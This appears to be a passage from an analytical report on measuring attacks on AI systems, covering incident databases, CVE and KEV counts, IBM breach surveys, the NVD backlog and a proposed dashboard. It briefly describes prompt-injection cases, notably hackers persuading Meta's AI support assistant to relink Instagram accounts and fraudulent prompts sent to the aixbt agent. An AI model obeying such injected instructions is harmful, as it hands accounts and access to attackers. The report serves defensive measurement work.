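The second database contains 20 of the 120 attacks in the first, or one in six. If it contains one in six of all attacks, its 80 entries imply a total of 480. The two databases together contain 180 different attacks, so about 300 are missing from both. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 310 to 620.

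The method assumes that both databases cover the same kinds of attack in the same period, that editors can recognise when two entries describe the same attack, and that attacks in one database are no more likely than other attacks to appear in the second. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because many AI databases rely on the news, so an attack that is widely reported is more likely to appear in both.

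Suppose there were 1,000 attacks but journalists wrote about only 200. Both databases take all their cases from the news. One includes 60% of the reported attacks, which is 120, and the other includes 40%, which is 80. If the two selections are independent, 24% of the 200 reported attacks, or 48, appear in both. The estimate is 120 × 80 / 48 = 200, which is the correct number of reported attacks but leaves out the other 800.

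Other mistakes push the estimate up. If editors failed to match half of the 20 shared attacks, perhaps because one database had removed the victims' names, the overlap would be 10 and the estimate 960. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which uses a more elaborate version of the method, raises a similar concern about the database it studies, which may list only the first few sources for each event and so make the overlap between sources look too small. The paper estimates that the records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. It also warns that a steady overall reporting share can hide changes, such as better reporting of large incidents while the average incident gets smaller.

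Statisticians have tried to allow for lists that depend on each other, as in *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020). For AI attacks, a second list with truly different sources, such as insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator, would help more. Estimates from two news-based databases could still serve as a rough minimum if the editors matched the entries carefully.

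### What would justify or refute a claim of rising attacks

With these remedies, reports can show a trend, so supporters of databases and reporting laws are right that the problem is manageable. But the remedies need exposure figures, attack dates and a stable group of reporters, which a collection of news stories doesn't provide. It would be reasonable to say that successful attacks per system are rising if:

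- A fixed panel with unchanged definitions and detection methods recorded more successful attacks per million agent tasks for at least a year, by more than chance and clustering could explain.
- The increase remained after correction for late reports, and after leaving out the largest reporter and the largest campaign.
- A source that does not rely on the panel's reports, such as an unchanged set of decoys or a repeated crawl, also showed more attempts.

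The claim that the *total* number of attacks is rising needs less evidence. It is enough to show that the rate per system held steady while the number of systems grew. A claim of greater harm needs separate evidence, such as more people affected or a higher median loss, and should not depend on one or two huge cases.

A jump that begins on the day a reporting law takes effect is no evidence of a rise, but it doesn't show that attacks stayed level either. The following would count against a claimed rise:

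- The panel's rate per system stayed flat or fell, with intervals narrow enough to rule out a sizeable increase. This would refute a rise in the rate, though the total might still be growing.
- The panel's rate fell faster than the number of systems grew, in a panel that resembled other users of AI. This would refute a rise in the total.
- Researchers reran the old search on the new period, or applied the old reporting rule to the new cases, and the increase disappeared.

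## What report counts, vulnerability counts and surveys show so far

None of the public sources on attacks on AI systems meets those conditions. They have no fixed panel of companies and no exposure figure, and most were designed to count something else, such as AI harms of any kind or software flaws. Nearly all their totals have risen steeply, and this section examines how much of each rise attackers could have caused.

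### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from experts and the public, which its editors group into incidents. Stanford University's yearly AI Index report used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber, a further increase of about 55%.

Few of these incidents are attacks on AI systems. In September 2026, the five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's front page were about two police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track women, a medical transcription tool that falsely recorded that a patient used drugs, a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and a knife attacker who reportedly used ChatGPT for planning.

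One of those five entries cited a news story from October 2022, nearly four years earlier. Late additions like this keep changing the figures for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in three databases, for incidents with a known start date. Half were recorded more than 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter more than 485 days after. The AI Index seems to have kept its original figure for 2024, so it compares counts taken about equally long after each of the two years ended. This is fairer than comparing the two years in today's database, provided that the delay hasn't changed.

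The OECD's monitor, which collects news stories mostly by machine, added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That is nearly as many each month as the AI Index counted in the AI Incident Database for the whole year. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged near-harms, while the OECD requires actual harm for an incident and lists the rest separately as hazards. The OECD's stricter definition should lower its count, so the gap probably comes from how the two collect stories.

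The same paper warns that the databases also include stories about general patterns or potential vulnerabilities rather than single events. For example, an AI model labelled OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026), an article about a wave of breaches, as one incident and filed it under digital security. The breaches were attacks using AI, so anyone who counted the monitor's digital security entries as attacks on AI would wrongly include this one.

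Companies add little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016, and could compare 1,901 of them with a company's US securities filings from before and after the incident. The companies had reported only 33 of these (1.7%) in their filings.

One of the 1,901 was a clear attack on an AI system. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's old one, by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Meta's January filing had listed prompt injection among its risks, but according to Allmendinger and colleagues the company later revised its wording without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as "deployers" of the assistant alongside Meta, so a program that used the deployer field to find the company responsible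 would also return the hackers.

### How few incidents are attacks on AI

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort incidents in the AI Incident Database into 24 types of risk. One type covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them, and its yearly totals are the closest thing in that database to a yearly count of attacks on AI. MIT shows these totals in an interactive chart, but its written findings include no figure for this type and are mostly about fraud. Malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025, and 329 of the 426 malicious-actor incidents are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation.

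Other researchers' figures give a rough idea of the security share. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, 9.09% fall under the same security heading. That heading includes vulnerabilities, so the share of attacks must be lower. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025. It classed 81 as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and seven as supply-chain problems, which leaves nine for everything else. Even if all 16 incidents in the last two groups were attacks on AI, they would make up only 12% of the total, although the misuse cases may also include some jailbreaks.

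If the RiskNet share also applied to the AI Incident Database, about 33 of its 362 incidents from 2025 would concern AI security. With so few cases, both chance and the language model's mistakes would noticeably affect the count. If the model wrongly classified 2% of the other 329 incidents as security incidents, the count would rise by six or seven.

MIT has so far tested its classification of incidents on only ten cases. For MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified the ten incidents, and researchers compared the results with those of eight language models. Several models did about as well as the experts, but only one of the incidents came from the privacy and security domain. MIT plans a larger test and will then reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which should keep the years comparable. For now, it describes the trends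 in its data as only indicative.

### Collections limited to AI security

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many of the incidents happened because organisations had not followed ordinary good practice in security and privacy. For direct attacks on AI models, they thought access control might help but found little research on good practice. They also complained that published accounts leave out too much about the company and its AI application for anyone to study the attackers' motives properly.

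Later collections of real cases are not much bigger. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) covers 93 threats, of which 26 came from real-world incidents in MITRE ATLAS, 12 from incidents in the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic papers. But Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found 89 attack scenarios in the same two databases, so the number depends heavily on what researchers accept as a case.

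Some newer collections are much larger. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index by the developer emmanuelgjr, has more than 7,000 entries, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 "incidents". Of the 6,639 entries that the second project could label, 6,297 (about 95%) came from three databases of software vulnerabilities, including the CVE list. These entries are flaws that somebody reported, whether or not anyone had exploited them. The first index has a column for CVE identifiers, so many of its entries are probably vulnerabilities too. The totals therefore don't show that attacks on AI have grown 200-fold since Grosse and colleagues counted 32.

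### Attacks that use AI

The best-documented yearly series is about attackers who use AI as a tool. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website by the security writer Daniel Miessler, lists 5 such attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Each entry is one operation, with a grade for the evidence that AI played a part:

- Confirmed (146 entries): the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that the attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts.
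- Strong (110 entries): a credible security company or agency infers it from traces, such as code that a language model seems to have written.
- Suspected (33 entries): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

The site warns that it counts published reports, which "show what got noticed and written up". Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers, while 201 have reports from one and 31 are known only through an incident database. One company's decision to publish can therefore change the chart. For example, all five entries for February 2024, nearly a fifth of that year's total, are about hacking groups that used ChatGPT.

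The counts for earlier years were also compiled retrospectively. Miessler (2026) wrote in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* on 18 November that building the site had taken "the last few weeks". A search in autumn 2026 will probably find reports from that year more easily than those from 2023, when investigators were also less likely to look for signs of AI. Part of the rise from 5 to 177 must come from these differences.

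A change in the kind of attack is harder to attribute to publishers becoming keener to write about AI. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Publishers would already have had good reason to write about such a case in 2024, when it would have been bigger news.

The site covers attacks using AI, but a few of its entries look like attacks on AI systems. In one from March 2025, someone sent fraudulent prompts to an AI agent called aixbt, and in several others, thieves hijacked access to paid AI models. A dashboard that imported the whole list as attacks using AI would misclassify these entries.

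### Vulnerability records

Researchers have counted AI-related CVE records in very different ways. Fluency Security, a security company, searched for flaws in AI frameworks and left out most products that only include some AI. For *Patch, track, repeat*, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, searched for about 25 names and phrases. Keller (2026) gave an estimate for the security company Zafran in *The 2025 Spike in Vulnerabilities Isn't the Full Story*. The security company TrendAI's report *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, used the broadest rule for what to count.

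| Source | What counts as AI-related | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | 4 | 13, for part of the year | more than tripled |
| Cisco Talos | Records with keywords such as "PyTorch", "ChatGPT" or "prompt injection" | 168 | 330 | up 96% |
| Keller | AI frameworks, software that runs models, and tools with AI built in | not given | 1,418 | not given |
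| Girnus and colleagues | Keyword search, then a language model's check, including graphics chips and their drivers | 1,583 | 2,130 | up 35% |

The largest figure for 2025 is more than 160 times the smallest. All the sources with two years of data show a rise, but those with broader rules for what to count show slower growth. This makes sense if flaws in language-model tools are increasing faster than flaws in older products such as graphics drivers, which make up about half of the TrendAI total since 2018.

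An academic count suggests that few of these flaws are in the AI itself. Maugeri classed roughly 2,000 of some 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, or about 1.57%, as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were traditional software flaws in products used to build AI. Fewer than 700, about 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks on AI models or their data.

Girnus and colleagues found 178 AI-related records in 2018 and 194 in 2020, then 539 in 2021. They attribute that jump to Google's audit of TensorFlow, its framework for building AI models. They think the recent growth is different because it covers many kinds of product. That rules out a single audit as the cause, but the growth could also come from many researchers starting to look at AI products at the same time. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, which TrendAI expected to bring more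 discoveries. Attackers may be following AI into production, as the report concludes, but flaws reported by researchers don't show that they are.

The sorting isn't perfect either. TrendAI lists 102 flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools. It dates 95 of them to 2025 and the other seven to before 2024. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, so those seven must have the wrong label or the wrong date.

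Counts for 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because AI systems have become good at finding flaws. *SoK* (2026) found that the number of CVE records crediting an AI system or its operator with the discovery grew by a factor of 8.8 per year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). These records cover all kinds of software, but AI products are software too, so the count of AI-related flaws would probably rise sharply even if attackers lost interest in AI products.

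The year of a CVE record does not reliably show when the flaw was first disclosed. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, points out that neither the CVE list nor the NVD tracks that date. Over 48,000 CVE records were published in 2025, but VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE record and many other flaws, tracked only 44,146 vulnerabilities for that year.

### AI products in the KEV catalog

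Attackers exploit very few of the vulnerabilities on the CVE list. VulnCheck found that they exploited less than 1% of software vulnerabilities in 2025, according to CIO Dive. The KEV catalog lists only vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, so it is a better guide to attacks than the table above.

Keller found at least 13 AI-related flaws among the 245 that CISA added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 5%. The article describes the 13 as a small part of 883, which would be 1.5%, but 883 is the number of newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's own, longer list.

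There is no matching figure for 2024, so the 13 for 2025 don't show a trend. The whole catalog grew faster in 2025, with 241 additions against 186 the year before by Cisco Talos' count, and the number of AI entries may just have grown with it. A count of the 2026 additions by the same rule would have to reach about 27 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the rise.

The rule for counting AI products would also need to be more exact. On 2 September 2026, CISA added seven flaws to its catalog, including ones in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) presented them as attacks on AI infrastructure. That description fits LiteLLM, but Kestra is a general tool for automating work, and Starlette is a general framework for web services, including many AI tools. Depending on the rule, CISA added either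 one or three AI products that day.

### IBM's breach surveys

IBM's yearly study of data breaches is the only survey with figures for two consecutive years. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts the survey, and IBM pays for it and analyses the results. IBM sells AI systems and security software, so it benefits if companies worry about the security of their AI.

IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. This was the first edition of IBM's breach study to examine AI security. In the next edition, announced in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 reported breaches of AI models or applications.

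All the organisations in both samples had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 20% is a share of breached organisations, and the share of all companies must be much lower. If one company in ten had a data breach that year, for example, the 20% would correspond to about 2% of all companies, plus any whose AI was attacked without a data breach.

The increase from 78 of 600 organisations (13%) to about 120 of 602 (20%) is too large to be a sampling fluke. But in 2025 another 8% said they did not know whether anyone had breached their AI. If all of those had been breached, the true share in 2025 was already 21%, and better detection alone could explain the rise. IBM's 2026 announcement gives no figure for organisations that didn't know.

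IBM's announcements don't include the survey question, and their wording differs slightly. The first refers to breaches "of" AI models or applications, and the second to a breach "targeting" them, which could include attacks aimed at an AI system that reached only the software around it. Companies also probably used more AI in the second year. The survey doesn't measure this, so its results can't distinguish a higher risk per system from a larger number of systems.

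Most of these breaches seem to have begun outside the model. In 2026 the most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). The most common cause the year before was supply-chain compromise, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. This supports NVIDIA's view that the problems are mostly in the software around the model.

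It also fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that many victims had neglected ordinary good practice. Among organisations with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI in the first survey and 92% in the second (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*). IBM treats the lack of controls as a cause of the breaches. Testing that would require the same figure for organisations without an AI breach. If 92% of those also lacked controls, the data would show no link between missing controls and breaches.

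The rise IBM reports in attacks using AI may come from comparing shares of different totals. IBM says that these attacks made up a quarter of malicious breaches in the 2026 edition, 56% more than a year earlier, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. But the 2025 announcement gave 16% as a share of all the breaches studied, which would include accidents. If half of the breaches in 2025 were malicious, 16% of all breaches would be 32% of the malicious ones, and the share would have fallen. IBM may also have worded the 2025 announcement loosely and meant 16% of malicious breaches.

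### Which kinds of attack are rising

The total number of attacks on AI systems has very probably risen since 2023, mainly because there are far more systems to attack. There is no good evidence yet that the average system faces more attacks, or that a larger share of attacks succeed.

The evidence that attacks have increased is strongest for the software around AI models. Few companies ran tools such as Langflow or LiteLLM in 2023, so attackers had few targets. Since then, CISA has listed flaws in both as exploited, and intruders have targeted decoys imitating both. Total attacks could have fallen only if attacks per server had dropped faster than the number of servers grew, and the decoy reports contain no sign of that. But most of those reports cover only a few weeks or months, too short a period to establish how much attacks grew each year.

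Attackers have also begun to hijack AI agents and assistants that can take actions, as they did at Cline and with Meta's support assistant. These cases are well documented and would hardly have been possible before companies gave such systems access to credentials and accounts, so a rise from almost nothing is credible here too. But nobody has published a yearly count of successful hijackings, and there are too few known cases to estimate a growth rate.

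It is too early to say whether indirect prompt injection on the web is rising or falling. Google's and Perplexity's counts moved in opposite directions around the start of 2026, and Khodayari and colleagues have published only one total, which can't show a trend.

IBM's figures suggest that more breached organisations are finding attackers in their AI systems, but they don't establish that more attackers are getting in. A third survey that asked the same question and published the share of "don't know" answers would help to show whether intrusions are increasing.

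The evidence of a rise is stronger for attacks that use AI than for any kind of attack on AI. Yearly totals exaggerate the rise by an unknown amount, but AI does some of the work in a growing share of cases, which is good evidence of a real change. That growing share does not show that AI systems are under heavier attack.

There is no yearly count of real attacks involving data poisoning, evasion, theft of models by query or extraction of training data. These attacks could still be common, because the owner of a poisoned or copied model might never find out, and a victim who did would usually have no public system for reporting and counting such attacks.

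## Whether a public record can be kept complete and up to date

Even if victims reported every attack on an AI system, somebody would have to keep reading the reports, merging duplicates and filling in missing details. Supporters of one central record want trained editors to do this work so that every entry follows the same rules. Others would link many separate records and check each entry only lightly, because they expect any central staff to fall behind. Records of ordinary software vulnerabilities provide evidence on both approaches, since hundreds of organisations write CVE records and a single US government team adds details to them for the NVD.

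### How the NVD fell behind

The NVD copies new CVE records automatically within about an hour, according to Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Enrichment, in which analysts add severity scores and product details, is slower.

NIST never cleared the backlog of unenriched records that began building up in early 2024. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, and about 48,000 new records came out in 2025, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The backlog therefore grew by roughly 6,000 records that year. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*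 (2026).

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers have exploited, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in critical software. Other new records still enter the NVD, but nobody is scheduled to enrich them. NIST also moved all backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". (Flaws in the KEV catalog were never part of the backlog, because analysts had always done those first.)

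The record of a flaw in an AI tool will usually lack the NVD's product name if nobody has exploited the flaw and the tool is neither critical software nor used by the federal government. Suppose flaws in AI tools rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while the share that NIST enriched fell from 90% to 40%. A dashboard that searched by NVD product name would show a fall from 900 to 800.

Users can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be enriched. This helps defenders, but a single AI security company that sent many requests could make flaws in AI products appear to surge.

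The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has already given one. EchoLeak got 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD, but a similar flaw would now usually have only the supplier's score. A chart of critical flaws based on NVD scores should therefore show a break in April 2026.

### The surge in flaws since the cutback

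The number of new CVE records was almost flat in 2025 and then rose steeply, by Epoch AI's count:

| Months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11,913 | 14,615 |
| April to June | 11,677 | 20,288 |
| July to September | 11,535 | 36,930 |
| October and November | 7,244 | 34,224 |

On 19 November 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gave a forecast of 96,000 CVE records for the year. The total passed that number the same month, according to Epoch AI's figures. NIST's analysts enriched about 3,500 records a month in 2025. At that pace, they could have enriched only about a fifth of the 17,223 records published in November 2026.

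AI-driven bug finding is probably the main cause. In April, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and gave trusted partners access to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic said that by 22 May the model had helped find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is more than the 8,734 CVE records with those ratings published from March to May, though not all the flaws were public yet. Future monthly totals will partly depend on how fast companies release such findings.

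The people who check these reports are struggling. At the CVE Program's July forum, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and flaws that AI tools had made up, and said automation had brought limited relief. Daniel Larson of CISA said some suppliers were too overloaded to confirm flaws on time, and that people were finding flaws in abandoned projects where nobody was clearly responsible for assigning an identifier.

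*AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The false records still reached the NVD, where they hardly affect the total of nearly 50,000 records a year. But the AI Incident Database may contain only about 33 AI security incidents from 2025, and 54 fakes would have raised that to about 87.

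So far, the government has responded mostly with plans. NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the NVD, with answers due by 13 October. In September, CISA published a plan for better CVE data, which covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that the plan would do nothing about the growing share of records without a machine-readable product name (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but does not publish the figures.

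### Who pays for the CVE list

A public record can also stop because its funding runs out. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE list was about to expire. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but that MITRE would add no new records after 16 April. A chart of new vulnerabilities would then have dropped to zero without any software becoming safer.

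CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. The Record put its value at $57.8 million, but this is not a yearly cost of the CVE list. The programme's annual budget is not public, so outsiders cannot work out what each record costs.

The programme's funding now seems fairly secure. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and the money has reportedly moved from whatever was left over in CISA's budget to a protected line, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The programme's 24-member board is largely advisory, and MITRE has the final say. Even board members can't see the contract. One asked for it again in January 2026, but the secretariat was unable to provide it, according to the CVE Board's minutes.

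Congress may give the arrangement a firmer legal basis. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. Officials later warned that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. That worry is reasonable, since the volume of records quadrupled in ten months. But without a law, a future administration could more easily withdraw funding.

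### The European database and GCVE

The funding scare encouraged several alternatives. The Stack reported that a CVE board member had announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to continue MITRE's work, and that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre had launched GCVE. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the programme faltered. The foundation has since become less keen to replace the existing system, now that the programme's funding looks secure.

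The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also runs a vulnerability database. Its entries are based on CVE identifiers, so defenders can easily match them with the American CVE list, but the database would lose much of its supply of new entries if the CVE Program stopped. Some Europeans have discussed changing the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead. That would make Europe less dependent on the United States, but defenders might again have to work out whether two names meant the same flaw, a problem the CVE list solved in 1999.

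GCVE goes further by letting each participating organisation assign its own identifiers without asking a central body for numbers. Each identifier includes a number for the organisation that issued it, so two organisations can't issue the same one by accident. No single funding cut can stop the whole system. However, two organisations can give the same flaw different identifiers, and no central editor can merge them or reject a false entry. Suppose there are 100 flaws a year, and 10 of them have an unnoticed duplicate in the first year and 40 in the second. The number of entries would rise from 110 to 140, or 27%, even though the number of flaws stayed the same.

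The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes, as a compromise, one global catalogue of identifiers funded and governed by many countries, with national or regional databases that add whatever their own users need. This fits what has happened since 2024. The numbering authorities share the work of writing records, and their output grew fourfold between January and November 2026. Enrichment depended on one team, which could not keep up even before that surge. Sharing the work also allowed invented flaws into the record, so a common catalogue would still need an editor who can withdraw false entries quickly.

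### Editing incidents by hand

Records of attacks on AI systems do not yet have the NVD's problem of scale. For 2025, the AI Incident Database lists about one incident of any kind a day, and perhaps less than one a week that concerns AI security. A few careful editors could handle that many, though the work would be difficult, mainly because each case requires judgement.

The database has about four reports for each incident. Its editors have to group them, or a much-discussed attack would count many times over.

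How to group attacks into incidents is often a matter of opinion. When hackers persuaded Meta's support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts, an editor could have recorded one incident, because the hackers used one weakness, or one incident for each account. Either rule could work in a yearly count if editors applied it to every similar case. If they counted 40 stolen accounts as 40 incidents one year and as one incident the next, the yearly totals would not be comparable.

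*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some types of case are ambiguous by nature. It concluded that editors can't avoid uncertainty about the cause, the severity, the extent of the harm or the technical details, and should design their procedures to cope with it. An editor recording an attack therefore needs a way to enter "unknown". An editor who has to choose between "deliberate" and "accidental" will sometimes guess, and the total will include those guesses as if they were facts.

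Careful editing doesn't keep the record up to date, either. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median delay of 117 days between the start of a harm and its entry in one of three databases. Much of that time may pass before any editor hears of the case, so hiring more editors would remove only part of the delay.

### Automated tagging and self-reporting

Automated reporting takes much less work per entry. One test program produced 88 AVID reports in a day, about as many as the AI Incident Database's editors would process in three months at one incident a day. But this comparison overstates the savings, because an AVID report of an automated test needs no research into what happened to a victim.

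The accuracy of automated tagging on real incidents is still uncertain. In the trial by Bieringer and colleagues, ChatGPT agreed with human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, and MIT has tested its newer system on only ten cases. Current models would probably do better than the version of ChatGPT in that trial, but someone would still have to check their tags. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of AI-generated software fixes needed no changes, yet people at the bank still reviewed the fixes. If incident tagging reached the same level, editors would do much less writing but would still have to read the incidents.

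Self-reporting leaves the database with very little work, because the company that knows most about the attack writes the report. But the company has to spend time on it and may prefer to say nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues checked incidents against securities filings and found that companies had mentioned fewer than 2% of them, though many may have been too minor to interest investors. Companies that do report may also understate the severity.

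These methods work best together. A company can supply details that no journalist has, a language model can draft the tags, and an editor can spend the time saved on duplicates and doubtful cases. The editor should record which method produced each tag, because a switch from human to automated tagging could change the totals.

### Which failures distort a trend

A steady delay or a steady gap leaves the trend intact, but a changing one does not.

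| What goes wrong | What a chart would show |
|---|---|
| Every entry arrives three months late | The right trend, three months late |
| Editors miss the same 30% of attacks every year | The right trend, at too low a level |
| A backlog grows, and the chart uses the date of the attack | A false fall in recent months |
| Reports double but editors can't process more, and the chart uses the date of entry | No rise at all |
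| Editors clear an old backlog, and the chart uses the date of entry | A false surge |
| Editors fall behind and take the worst cases first | A false rise in average severity |
| Duplicates become more common | A false rise |

Charting records by date of entry can mislead. The NVD enriched at least 45% more records in 2025 than in 2024, but that rise partly reflects how fast its analysts worked. Corrections to old records can also distort a chart. The CVE Program was due to start tidying the date formats in old records in February 2026. According to the CVE Board's minutes, many of those records would then appear as modified, which would produce a spike in any chart based on the date of last modification.

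Missing details can also create an apparent trend in one category. About 41% of the CVE records from 2022 in Epoch AI's data have no usable severity score, compared with 6% of those from 2024. The number rated critical more than doubled between those years, from 1,656 to 3,759, but the share of scored records rated critical fell slightly, from 11% to 10%. Much of the apparent rise came from a longer list and fewer records without a score.

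New contributors can have a similar effect. The Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and started assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. If a large AI provider started recording every hijacked agent, its entries could dominate an AI database in the same way. Editors should not discourage this, but they could show the provider's entries separately until there were enough years to compare.

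A growing backlog is less harmful if readers can see it. The usual correction for late reports can then help, but it assumes that the missing entries will eventually arrive, and many of the NVD's "Not Scheduled" records may never be enriched. NIST does show the status of all CVE records on a live page, so a reader who sees the number of enriched records falling can check whether the number of unenriched ones is growing.

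## How a public dashboard could be built

Most of the parts for a public dashboard of attacks on AI systems already exist: a list of vulnerabilities, decoy servers, an archive of the web, and people who edit incident records. The following design is a proposal for combining them. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and supporters of each approach to recording attacks would probably change something in it.

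### Four series kept apart

The dashboard would show disclosed vulnerabilities, attempts recorded by fixed sensors, confirmed incidents, and harm as separate figures, with no combined total. Adding together three Langflow flaws, 15,000 successful hits on VulnCheck's decoys, and zero incidents would give about 15,000 "attacks on AI", even though none of them hurt anyone.

| Series | Source | Unit | Exposure figure | Updated |
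|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | CVE records for a published list of AI products, plus confirmed flaws that suppliers did not number | One flaw | Products on the list | Weekly |
| Attempts on decoys | An unchanged set of decoy servers | Distinct source addresses, and campaigns | Number of decoys × days online | Daily |
| Attempts on the web | The same search of each web archive | Websites with new malicious instructions | Websites searched | Monthly |
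| Incidents confirmed | Public reports, private submissions and a fixed panel of companies | One incident | Tasks performed by the panel's AI agents | Monthly |
| Harm | The incident records | People affected, money lost and hours of disruption, each shown separately | Incidents for which the figure is known | Quarterly |

The two rows for attempts belong to one series, but they have different units and need separate charts.

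Editors would decide once a year which products count as AI products. That would determine in advance whether CISA's additions to the KEV catalog on 2 September 2026 included one AI product or three. The chart would also show how many of the listed flaws attackers had exploited.

The first row draws on the existing vulnerability system, so it needs hardly anything new. The other rows are needed because some serious flaws never get a CVE identifier, and a KEV entry doesn't show how many attacks took place. Decoys measure attacks more directly than incidents, which depend on victims noticing an attack and telling somebody. But the dashboard needs incidents to show harm, because a decoy has no customers whose data it could leak.

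### Shadowserver as a model

The best working example is the public dashboard run by Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure machines and sends free warnings to the people responsible for them. The dashboard covers cyberattacks in general. Shadowserver's *Dashboard overview* describes separate datasets for exposed machines, machines with a known security problem, attacks on decoys, and infected machines that contact "sinkholes", servers that defenders run to intercept those machines' traffic.

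On Shadowserver's dashboard, readers can rank exploited flaws by distinct source addresses or by total attempts. They can also adjust a world map for each country's population or number of internet users. Since 2023 the list of flaws has shown which ones are in the KEV catalog, according to *New Dashboard Attack Statistics Enhancements* (Shadowserver, 2023).

How a dashboard ranks AI threats can depend on whether it counts requests or the addresses they come from. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes reports on decoys, described one dataset in which probes for AI models and agents made up only about 200 requests, far fewer than scans for an ordinary web framework. But one type of AI probe, which checks for a server that connects models to tools, came from 49 addresses, more than any other category. This probe would be at the top of a dashboard that ranked threats by addresses but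 near the bottom if it ranked them by requests.

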